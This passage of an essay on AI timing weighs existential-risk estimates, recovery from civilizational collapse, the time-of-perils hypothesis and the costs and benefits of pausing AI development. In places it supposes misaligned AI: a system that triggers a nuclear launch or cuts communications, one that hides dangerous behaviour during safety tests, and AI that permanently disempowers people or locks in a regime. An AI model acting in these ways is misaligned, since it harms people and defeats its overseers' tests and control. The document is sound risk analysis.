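The superforecasters' figures need the same correction. Subtracting their AI forecast from their 1% total leaves about 0.6%, but their forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to only 0.09%. The first estimate of the background hazard is about seven times the second. The superforecasters forecast the total separately, so the difference may reflect dangers that the individual forecasts didn't cover, or it may just be inconsistency.

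Century-long risk estimates also include dangers from technologies that nobody has invented yet. Much of Ord's remainder comes from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers that he expects to grow. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, mostly from emerging or future technology. One possible example is mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. Such dangers might well arise during a fifty-year delay, but few would arise during a five-year one.

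The remaining mistake is to treat an average as this year's hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the hazard rate as changing with the level of technology, so it can be low now and high later. The superforecasters seem to expect such a rise. They put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2030 at 0.01%, or about 0.001% a year, with almost none of it from AI. Their total for the whole period to 2100 averages ten times as much a year.

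In an online discussion of Ord's total, one participant suggested 1% a century, or 0.01% a year, as a reasonable estimate of the present hazard, with most of it coming from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If four-fifths of it comes from things that already exist, halting technological growth would reduce it only to 0.8% a century. The 1% is a guess, but it shows how small a part of Ord's total the present hazard could be. The table shows how this affects the risk incurred during a ten-year delay.

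| How the yearly hazard is worked out | Chance of catastrophe in a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| Ord's total, spread evenly over the century | 1.8% |
| Ord's total without AI, spread evenly | 0.8% |
| Ord's total without AI, starting at 0.01% a year and rising steadily | 0.17% |
| A constant 1% a century | 0.1% |

An average can also understate the current risk. The danger of nuclear war in October 1962 was far above any average for the century, and the specialists forecast that a war between Russia and NATO would raise it similarly now. Anyone deciding whether to wait another year before building advanced AI needs an estimate for that year that accounts for any crisis under way.

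### A range for the yearly hazard

For extinction from sources other than AI, a defensible range is 0.001% to 0.1% a year, or one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The low end comes from the superforecasters, whose forecast to 2030 and the sum of whose separate forecasts to 2100 both imply slightly more than 0.001% a year. The experts' figures for nuclear war and pathogens add up to about 0.02% a year. The high end is a little above Ord's average annual risk without AI. That is high for the present year, since his figure includes permanent disasters short of extinction and risks from inventions still to come, but it leaves some room for dangers nobody has thought of.

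The present hazard is more likely to be in the lower half of that range than near the top. None of these estimates supports an extinction risk of 1% a year, the highest value in the earlier illustrations. A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is much more likely than extinction, with a chance of around 0.1% a year based on the superforecasters' figures excluding AI.

The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. In the earlier example, with a 20% launch risk and 10% yearly safety progress, Binder's rule gives a wait of 30 years at the top of the range and 76 years at the bottom.

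## Catastrophes that can be recovered from and those that cannot

A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. This matters for deciding when to build advanced AI because a small yearly risk of catastrophe builds up to near-certain ruin only if humanity cannot recover and try again.

Suppose that each time humanity reaches modern technology, it has a 60% chance of achieving lasting safety and a 40% chance of collapsing first. If humanity can't recover from any collapse, its chance of reaching safety is 60%. If it recovers from 95% of collapses and each new attempt has the same odds, the chance is 97%. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* develops this approach with more stages, from a short struggle for survival to the settlement of other stars.

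Such calculations use the impersonal view. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people now alive. If he is right, most of the expected harm from a catastrophe comes from the chance that it is permanent.

### From event risk to absorbing risk

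The hazard in a survival model should be the yearly chance of the event, h, multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it, p. If p is the same for every event, the chance of getting through t years without a permanent loss is e^(−hpt). If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 1% chance of no recovery, the hazard is 0.01% a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is 63%, but the chance of one that humanity never recovers from is about 1%.

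In the earlier example, where the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the best wait from eight years to 53. Someone who mistook the 1% risk of war for the risk of ruin would launch 45 years too early and have a 90.8% chance of success instead of 99.4%.

The value of p is the chance that a nuclear war causes a global collapse multiplied by the chance that such a collapse is permanent. If a tenth of nuclear wars caused a global collapse and a tenth of collapses were permanent, p would be 1%. Someone who thinks recovery from a collapse is 90% likely should therefore not use 10% for p. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that an estimate of the chance of recovery must be explicit if it assumes a collapse has already happened. It also distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether it ends. Societies could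 remain much poorer for centuries and still recover, and they wouldn't have to recreate today's institutions to do so.

Forecasters usually count an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, a threshold well short of a permanent loss. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a catastrophe of this size would probably not permanently change humanity's course. The paper therefore uses forecasts of such events only to set an upper limit on the chance of a disaster that sends people "back to the stone age".

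### Whether survivors could rebuild

Even an enormous death toll would probably leave enough people to continue the species. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed. She calls it very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

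Even the higher of the two nuclear-winter estimates in the previous section, more than five billion deaths, would leave up to about three billion people alive. Rodriguez expects survivors to live on stored food at first, then on fishing and on farming wherever the climate still allowed it. They would have to manage without normal farming for a decade at most. Many would lack the skills to feed themselves, like the men of the Franklin expedition, who starved in the Arctic although the Inuit had lived there for thousands of years. But one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers.

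Her optimism also comes from the number of separate groups that would have to fail. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If there is a 5% chance of a disaster that no group can survive, extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez accepts that correlation would raise her figures, but points out that few catastrophes strike everywhere equally. A nuclear winter might end farming in the Northern Hemisphere but not in all of the Southern.

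Her analysis covers survival for about a generation. She leaves out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and permanent dystopia, so her low extinction estimates don't show that p is low.

Evidence about rebuilding comes mostly from history. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet European states and crafts survived. The end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, include a popular estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10% of the world's population, compared with 2.6% for the Second World War, though MacAskill warns that such figures are highly uncertain. These cases show that civilization can survive enormous losses, but they are weaker evidence about a global collapse that leaves no region intact to help the others.

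*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) reviews evidence on how long societies take to rebuild. Archaeological data covering 30,000 years suggest that most populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, and the longest recovery took 2,000 years. Populations that had declined more often recovered faster, which is a bad sign for the modern world because it has had little practice at recovering. If humanity fell back completely to foraging, Jehn estimates that recovery would take about 5,000 years under favourable conditions: 2,000 to establish agriculture, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialize. He thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is likely but is much less sure that societies would industrialize again, since industrialization arguably began independently only once.

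At the natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, five thousand years adds only about a 0.6% chance of extinction. A small population would face a higher risk, but the greater worry is that rebuilding would stop partway.

The usual reason for expecting recovery to stall is that resources have been exhausted. People have already burned much of the easily accessible coal. The online essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes a passage in which MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, but below 90% once the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. Jehn notes that survivors could melt down metal that earlier generations had already refined, though according to the essay much of it would corrode within perhaps 500 years. Survivors who fell back only to pre-industrial conditions could use a good deal of it while rebuilding, but the descendants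 of people who returned to foraging probably could not.

The essay's main argument is that even a full recovery might leave humanity with worse prospects. A rebuilt civilization would have to survive another period with weapons capable of destroying it, and scarcer resources might make that period longer. In the most optimistic version, the dangerous period lasts 120 years, of which 80 have passed, and the chance of collapse is 0.1% a year. Humanity then has a 96% chance of getting through. If scarcity made the next dangerous period four times as long as the first, the chance of getting through it would be 62%. If it were 16 times as long, the chance would be 15%, so a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by 84% even if recovery were certain.

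If that is right, p should be the share of humanity's prospects that a collapse destroys, which can be far larger than the chance of never rebuilding. The table applies this to a global collapse with a yearly chance of 0.01%. Superforecasters put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at roughly 0.1%, and the 0.01% comes from guessing that one in ten such catastrophes would bring down civilization everywhere.

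| Effect of a collapse | Share of prospects lost | Absorbing hazard per year | Best wait under Binder's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery 95% likely, prospects then as good as before | 5% | 0.0005% | 83 years |
| Recovery 90% likely, prospects then as good as before | 10% | 0.001% | 76 years |
| Recovery certain, next dangerous period four times as long | 36% | 0.0036% | 63 years |
| Recovery certain, next dangerous period 16 times as long | 84% | 0.0084% | 55 years |

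The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. The slowdown is, according to the essay, extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. One reader suggested that a society with fewer non-renewable resources would have to be more sustainable and might be less prone to collapse. Less accessible uranium could also mean fewer nuclear weapons, which would lower the yearly danger even as the period grew longer. The essay's highest figure for the yearly danger, 1.6%, comes from near misses in the nuclear age, so it counts every nuclear war as a collapse of civilization. Converting event risk to absorbing risk is meant to prevent this error.

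Even in the last row, the background hazard is in the lower half of the range from 0.001% to 0.1% a year. But the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, at slightly more than 0.001% a year, don't include unrecoverable collapse. Adding it could double their figure or multiply it several times.

Governments can also reduce p directly. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and recover. It treats the share of knowledge and resources that survives, and the delay before rebuilding, as things people can improve in advance. Its examples include stores of essential knowledge and the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples. In the survival model, halving p lowers the absorbing hazard by the same amount as halving the chance of war does.

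### Meeting AI after a collapse

A rebuilt civilization would eventually face the decision about advanced AI again, perhaps in a worse position. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a successful transition if no collapse occurs first. After a collapse, it has a 95% chance of rebuilding but then only an 80% chance of success, because the new world is more divided or its rulers are more reckless. The collapse therefore lowers its overall chance from 90% to 76%, a relative drop of about 16%. The drop would be only 5% if the chance of success after rebuilding were still 90%. If the survivors were more careful and had a 95% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 90%, and by this narrow measure the collapse would have done no harm.

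Centuries of rebuilding after a collapse would add little or nothing to what anyone knows about making AI safe, because people who are relearning metallurgy aren't studying AI. Some existing knowledge would probably be lost as well. A smaller catastrophe is more likely to give safety researchers useful extra time. For example, a war that destroyed the main chip factories could delay AI by a decade while research continued elsewhere. The same war would probably leave governments less willing to cooperate, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. The possible extra time is too speculative to justify counting a war as less dangerous.

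### Permanent losses without mass death

Past dictatorships have ended partly because dictators die and their successors change course. AI might remove that limit and make a global tyranny, such as Ord's "world in chains", permanent. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill cites Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "there would be no question of the machines dying", and he thinks several AI systems together might lock in a set of values even if none of them is an AGI. The people in charge need not be cynical, since Ord, whom MacAskill quotes, observes that even reasonable moral views often imply that they should be locked in, so that a rival view can't take over with supposedly disastrous results.

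Humanity's chance of recovering from a tyrannical regime depends on how the regime's yearly chance of falling compares with the yearly chance of extinction. If these are 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance that the regime falls first is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, though the tyranny would still last about nine centuries on average. If the regime's yearly chance of falling is only 0.001%, the chance of recovery drops to 9%. Forecasts of extinction leave out this danger. It belongs in the transition risk if advanced AI would create the regime, and in the risk of waiting if weaker AI or the enforcement of a pause would.

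A permanent ban on advanced AI might also be a state the world cannot leave. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent, especially under a tightly enforced global agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, though perhaps not if one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

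But a ban without an end date isn't necessarily permanent. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The formula for tyranny applies here too. If a ban has a 1% chance of repeal each year and the annual background hazard is 0.01%, the chance that catastrophe comes before repeal is about 1%. If the hazard is 0.1%, the chance is 9%.

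The case for a pause is weaker if there is a real chance that the pause becomes permanent. In the earlier example with a background hazard of 0.1%, waiting 30 years raised the chance of success from 80% to 96.1%. If a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, as Binder's model implies, waiting is still worthwhile if the chance of permanence is below about 17%. If a world that never builds advanced AI is half as good as a successful transition, that limit rises to 35%. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without advanced AI has much less reason to fear a permanent ban.

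### AI failures that humanity could survive

The correction for recovery applies to transition risk as well as background risk. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* suggests that a less capable system might cause a recoverable collapse by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. Discounting nuclear war because humanity might recover, while treating every AI failure as permanent, biases the comparison towards delay.

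If half of the AI failures in the 20% launch risk would leave humanity's prospects intact, the relevant risk is 10%. The risk threshold for launching under Binder's rule doesn't change, but if safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the risk falls to that threshold about seven years earlier.

But a failure can be unrecoverable even if people survive it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. For example, they might rebuild their cities under an AI they could never remove. A world run by AI systems that reason about morality and can change their minds is harder to classify. MacAskill says he feels clueless about whether such a world would be better or worse than one tied to human values. Losing control of an AI would be recoverable if people could later persuade or remove it, but the more capable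 the AI is, the less they should count on being able to do either.

### Why recovery matters less to people now alive

The correction for recovery matters little on a person-affecting view, which counts a catastrophe's deaths in full even if humanity recovers. The relevant risk is then the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the share of living people it kills. Bostrom suggests treating the risk from AI similarly, as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. If nuclear war has a 1% yearly chance and would kill 60% of people, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the average person's yearly risk of death, which is 60 times the absorbing hazard in the earlier example.

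Recovery would also come too late for most survivors. If an industrial economy took 500 years to return, someone with 40 years left to live would be no better off than if it never returned. Either way, they would lose any chance of the longer life that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring.

In Bostrom's life-year model, adding this war risk to ordinary mortality raises the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 3.1%. If safety research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year and a successful launch would also end the war risk, the launch risk at which launching is best rises from about 19% to 23%. The change is modest because people already face a high risk of death from ordinary causes.

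## Whether a successful transition would end the background risk

Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, and much of the case for building AI soon depends on that assumption. If people would still face the same risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens afterwards, launching would add the transition risk without making anyone safer.

The assumption is a version of the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that life on many planets eventually invents the means to destroy itself, and that some civilizations limit their inventions and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. David Thorstad quotes the passage in *High risk, low reward*, an article that tests the hypothesis. Derek Parfit's related idea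 was that we live at the "hinge of history", an especially influential time. In Ord's version of the hypothesis, humanity stands at a precipice for the next century or few centuries, and the risk falls away if humanity survives that period.

Sagan thought humanity would escape the danger by becoming wiser and settling other planets. The case for hastening AI depends on the more specific claim that advanced AI would end the danger sooner than anything else would.

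### If some of the risk remains

Let h0 be the background hazard before launch and h1 the yearly hazard after a successful one. At a constant hazard h, humanity can expect to survive for 1/h years. If it never launches, it can expect 1/h0 years. If it launches now with a transition risk of x, it can expect (1 − x)/h1. Launching gives the longer expected survival if

x < 1 − h1/h0.

The right-hand side is the share of the hazard that a successful transition removes. Bostrom gives a parallel formula for individual lives, with death rates in place of hazards.

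The table sets h0 at 0.1% a year. The Stern Review on climate change used the same figure for the yearly chance of extinction, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The last column assumes that safety research lowers the transition risk by 10% a year.

| Effect of success on the hazard | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Expected survival after success | Chance of lasting 10,000 years after success | Risk at which to stop waiting and launch |
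|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by half | 50% | 2,000 years | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Cut by 90% | 90% | 10,000 years | 37% | 0.9% |
| Cut by 99.9% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 years | 99% | 1.0% |

A 50% limit looks very permissive when success only halves the hazard. It follows from counting only expected years, which makes an even chance of immediate extinction or another 2,000 years as good as an expected 1,000. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries should set a much lower limit. With a 20% transition risk and a halved hazard, launching lowers humanity's chance of surviving to any date within the next 446 years and raises it for later dates.

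The condition also limits the earlier result that any gamble is eventually worth taking. If nobody can reduce a 99% transition risk, the gamble is worthwhile only if success would remove more than 99% of the hazard.

Waiting is usually an option too. If the transition risk falls at a rate λ, expected survival is longest when humanity launches at a risk of

q* = (h0 − h1)/(h0 + λ),

which is Binder's threshold multiplied by the share of the hazard removed. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is 30 years if success ends the hazard, 31 if it removes 90% and 37 if it removes half. The date moves so little because a safer future raises the cost of a failed launch as well as the cost of delay. Someone who expects AI to make humanity almost perfectly safe therefore has a much stronger reason to build it eventually, but only a slightly stronger reason to build it soon, as long as waiting makes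 the launch safer.

### Why a very long future needs a hazard near zero

People who take the impersonal view often have in mind a future of millions or billions of years, and halving today's hazard would fall far short of making that likely. According to a summary of Thorstad's working paper on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk, the risk per century has to be around one in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Ord's figure for the coming century is one in six, about a hundred thousand times higher.

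Thorstad also shows that the value of reducing risk now depends on how much risk remains later. In his model, every century that humanity survives has equal value, and the risk is 20% a century until the perilous period ends. If that period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human existence when the later risk is 0.1% a century, but only 1.6 centuries when the later risk is 1%.

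Reducing risk is also worth less the longer the perilous period lasts. With a later risk of 0.1%, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, but 0.1 centuries if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same daily chance all year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

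If the background risk ends only when advanced AI is built, delaying AI prolongs that risk. This is a serious argument against delaying AI for many centuries, but a weak one against waiting thirty years. Even at Thorstad's deliberately pessimistic rate of 20% a century, a thirty-year wait would carry about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

### How AI might make the world safe

Since nuclear war and engineered pathogens make up most of the known background risk, h1 depends mainly on what AI would do about them. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help states avoid war and advise leaders on the likely consequences of their biggest decisions. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, gave a more detailed list in 2022, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces. He thinks that if civilization survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite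 likely approach zero within a few centuries.

Shulman expects cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization everywhere to protect against pathogens. These would physically obstruct a new virus from its first day, whatever its design, so nobody would need to invent a vaccine in time. He also expects advanced technology to protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter, and small local supply chains to regrow after a disruption. Those measures would lower the chance that a war destroys humanity, though they wouldn't prevent the war itself.

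His most ambitious proposal is for AI police systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction, potentially for billions of years. Ordinary arms-control treaties lapse when governments change their minds or suspect each other of cheating. If rival states built and inspected the enforcing systems together, no state would have to trust a system built by another. This is the only proposal on the list that could plausibly keep the risk of war near zero for a very long time. It is also uncomfortably close to Ord's world in chains, because the same systems could enforce a tyrant's orders for just as long. Central control may therefore lower h1 partly by raising the transition risk.

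The argument from wiser decisions is weaker. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how humanity would become wise enough to reduce risk so drastically. One possible way is through greater unity between nations. A government responsible for 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if it governed the whole world. For China or India, each with more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than the hypothesis needs. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

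His limit of twenty is too strict for war, because united countries would have no great-power rivals to fight, whether or not they cared about future generations. AI could also improve advice much faster than human institutions have improved. But good advice lowers the hazard only if leaders follow it, and governments already ignore a lot of it.

### Why the danger might continue

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Defensive inventions can be dangerous too. Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same methods to send one towards Earth.

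Advanced AI would speed up invention of both kinds. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. If he is right, AI that obeys its users could still raise the background risk, because some users will want weapons.

Much then depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, by David Bernard, describes two ways in which AI could remove the danger from pathogens. Technology might favour defence, or at least not favour attack. Otherwise, AI would have to stop everyone from using pathogens as weapons, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. Bernard thinks existing evidence can't settle whether the technology will favour attack or defence.

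Later AI systems are another source of risk that h0 doesn't include. Even if the first superintelligence is aligned, somebody might later build a misaligned one or take control of an obedient one. One participant in an online discussion suggested that later misaligned systems might carry an extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century. On Ord's figures, the background risk without AI is 7.4% per century. If success removed all of that but added a 5% risk from later AI, it would cut the hazard by only a third, and launching now would beat never launching only if the transition risk were below 33%. If the background risk today is instead 1% per century, success with the same 5% added risk would leave humanity less safe than before.

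The reply in that discussion was that a rogue AI would arrive too late. The solar system could support trillions of aligned AI systems for every person now alive. Once they were using its resources, a rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no room to grow explosively. This is a good reply if the rogue AI needs resources to win. It is less convincing if one attacker with a small laboratory can do irreparable damage, so it too assumes that defence is at least as strong as attack.

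Competition between AI systems could also be dangerous even if each system is safe on its own. Companies or states might use obedient systems against one another and be unable to agree on limits. In another discussion, one participant estimated about a 50% chance that such interactions would cause extinction some years after individually safe systems were running. Another replied that people could ask those systems to solve the bargaining problem. That might work if the parties want an agreement and only lack a way to enforce it, but it would do little if a government thinks it can win.

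Such dangers are best counted as part of the transition risk if they come in a burst during the ten years after launch, and in h1 if they continue indefinitely. Counting the same danger in both overstates the case against launching. Someone who judges the launch a success as soon as the first system behaves well may leave the danger out altogether.

### Thorstad's critique and the value of a small chance

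Thorstad's main complaint is that people have asserted the time of perils hypothesis far more than they have defended it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has had little strong defence and offer their own, based on richer societies spending more on safety. Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), but in the later article he reaches the milder conclusion that the arguments for it are inconclusive. He has explained that he uses "inconclusive" to let readers judge for themselves how badly the arguments fare.

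Thorstad says in a footnote that he won't address the version of the time of perils hypothesis that matters most here, in which AI ends the perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every risk. He gives good reasons to doubt that wisdom or space settlement would bring safety soon. Those reasons make the hypothesis depend more heavily on AI, but they don't show that AI would fail to end the perils.

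Rethink Priorities divides the AI version into 18 premises and concludes that a low credence in it is reasonable. Many of the premises concern how valuable the future would be or whether AI is dangerous. Five bear directly on h1: aligned AI can solve the other risks, it prevents misaligned AI, it stays aligned, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unknown danger remains. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. The five are probably not independent, since an AI able to defeat every pathogen would probably also be good at stopping rival systems, so the true figure is probably higher for the same individual odds. The hazard could also fall a lot, though not completely, without all five holding.

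Even a low probability of ending the background risk may be enough to guide the decision. In a forum exchange about Thorstad's argument, one participant said that what matters is whether humanity has any chance of reaching a very safe state, rather than whether it is likely to. If no achievable arrangement of society brings the risk very low, the future will be fairly short whatever anyone decides. Nearly all of the expected future therefore lies in the cases where such an arrangement exists, and those cases should guide the decision.

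The same participant thought risk per century was a misleading measure. Suppose a crew must raise a sail once, with a 50% chance of falling overboard, and is otherwise safe. If nobody knows when they will try, the estimated risk might be about 17% in the next century and still 0.01% in the hundredth, declining slowly even though the danger ends once the sail is up. A sceptic answered that nuclear weapons remained a danger after they were invented, and asked why the risk wouldn't settle at 1% a century. The first participant accepted that it might, and that the future would then be much shorter, but thought some chance of a safer outcome was enough.

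The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of cutting an annual hazard of 0.1% by 99.9% and otherwise changes nothing. Expected survival after a successful launch is then 100,900 years, so launching beats never launching if the transition risk is below 99%. Averaging the two hazards instead of the survival times would wrongly put that limit at 10%. A launch near the 99% limit has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching safety and almost certainly kills everyone. Many people would refuse it whatever the expected value, and Rethink Priorities notes that such gambles fail under decision theories that give less weight to small probabilities.

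The reply also applies to a world that never builds advanced AI, since that world might reach a safe state by another route. If p1 is the chance of lasting safety after a successful launch and p0 is the chance without a launch, launching improves the chance of lasting safety only if the transition risk is below 1 − p0/p1. With p1 at 50% and p0 at 5%, the limit is 90%. If p0 is 40%, the limit falls to 20%. One writer whom Rethink Priorities quotes expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because of synthetic biology, which implies a p0 near zero. People who share Sagan's hope that humanity can learn to limit its own inventions should set p0 much higher and accept a much lower transition risk.

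## Whether extra time makes the transition safer

In Binder's rule, λ is the rate at which the launch risk falls while humanity waits. λ depends on what happens during the wait, because time alone doesn't lower the risk.

People could use the extra time to make the transition safer. Researchers could find better ways to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and testers could get better at catching dangerous behaviour before release. Governments could train inspectors and pass laws, and everyone could learn from living with weaker systems.

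Other changes could make the launch more dangerous. Computing power could accumulate until somebody uses it all at once, more companies and states could become able to build advanced AI, and careful developers could lose their lead to careless ones. λ reflects the balance of all these changes, so it could be negative. In that case, waiting would raise the launch risk and add background risk.

Whether extra time helps also depends on what developers delay. Binder's model assumes that researchers are making one kind of system safer. If developers postpone the launch but keep making their models more capable, the extra time makes the transition safer only if safety work improves faster than the models become dangerous.

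### The argument over a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many well-known researchers signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because safety researchers need capable systems to experiment on. People still make much the same arguments, though they now have some evidence from real pauses.

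The case for a pause is strong because even slow progress in safety research would justify waiting. In 2022, McAleese guessed that launching a superintelligence immediately would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. At that pace, it would take about fifty years to make a launch safe. With a 50% launch risk, however, a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the top of the plausible range, lowers the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points a year. Research would have to be less than one-twentieth as productive as McAleese guessed before waiting stopped being worthwhile.

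McAleese based his guess on assumptions rather than measurements. He expected progress to slow once the easiest problems had been solved, but he also expected more researchers to join the field and their experiments to become more relevant as the design of the final system became clearer. He assumed these effects would roughly cancel out.

The best argument against a pause is therefore that it could do harm by changing how suddenly advanced AI arrives and who builds it. Opponents can't rely on safety research being slow.

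### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* is a stock of cheap, powerful computing hardware that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers normally use all of it to train a new model each year. If a ban stops training for five years while chips keep improving, the first model afterwards can use 32 times as much computing power as the last one before the ban. Without the ban, people would have seen four models of intermediate size first, and might have noticed a dangerous tendency while it was still weak.

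Algorithms can accumulate in the same way if researchers keep inventing them during the pause. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that the world would have missed its chance to adapt to weaker systems. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware, by which point no government could control them.

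McAleese worries more that the number of builders will grow. As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations can afford to build a superintelligence. They may have no safety staff, and inspectors will find them harder to spot than a few giant laboratories. Having more builders would also intensify competition and make coordination harder.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that every pause is harmful. An overhang grows with the length of the delay, so a six-week pause in the example above would add only about 8% to the available computing power. A longer pause could limit chips as well as training. McAleese thinks slowing hardware progress would keep the number of builders small without using up research time, though he expects it to be difficult. Chipmakers would also have less reason to expand if nobody could use their products to train larger models,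 although demand for running existing models would continue.

Even a substantial overhang needn't cancel the benefit of extra time. If research lowers a 20% launch risk by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the risk falls to 11.8% after five years. The sudden jump would have to raise that risk by about 70% to return it to 20%.

A pause by one careful developer can more easily increase the total risk. Suppose the leading developer would launch at a 10% risk, but a pause would let it reduce that to 7%. If its closest rival would launch at a 30% risk, the pause raises the total risk whenever it gives the rival more than a 13% chance of launching first.

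### Bostrom's phases

If safety research needs capable systems, as Belrose argues, the usefulness of a pause depends on when it happens. Bostrom models this by letting the rate of safety progress change over time. Before AGI-capable systems exist, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have such a system, they can test it under restrictions, increase its abilities slowly, build oversight specifically for it and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

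The table gives the rates from one group of his scenarios. The last column shows what they imply for a system that carries a 20% risk when it first becomes available.

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI-capable systems exist | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 20% |
| First months with the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
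| The next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 8.1% or 6.2% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The first 3.6 months of work with the real system reduce the risk as much as seven years of earlier work that reduces it by 5% a year. A short pause at that stage is therefore much more valuable than the same pause earlier. Bostrom adds a political reason to wait until that stage, since people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

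If capable systems already exist and later progress is 5% a year, the best choice in his model is to launch at once when the risk is 1%, and to pause for 3.6 months when it is 5%, about 16 months at 20%, and more than six years at 80%. These pauses end exactly when he assumes that progress slows down. The model explains why a late pause could be short, but the pause lengths come almost directly from the phase lengths he assumes.

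Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. The burst might be smaller than he expects if a dangerous model hides its behaviour during tests, or if researchers can't trust its help. The burst might also be spread over many models, since developers learn something from every new system they build.

### Why the model sometimes favours a faster approach

If safety progress is much faster once capable systems exist, it can make sense to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop capable systems quickly and then slow down before fully deploying them.

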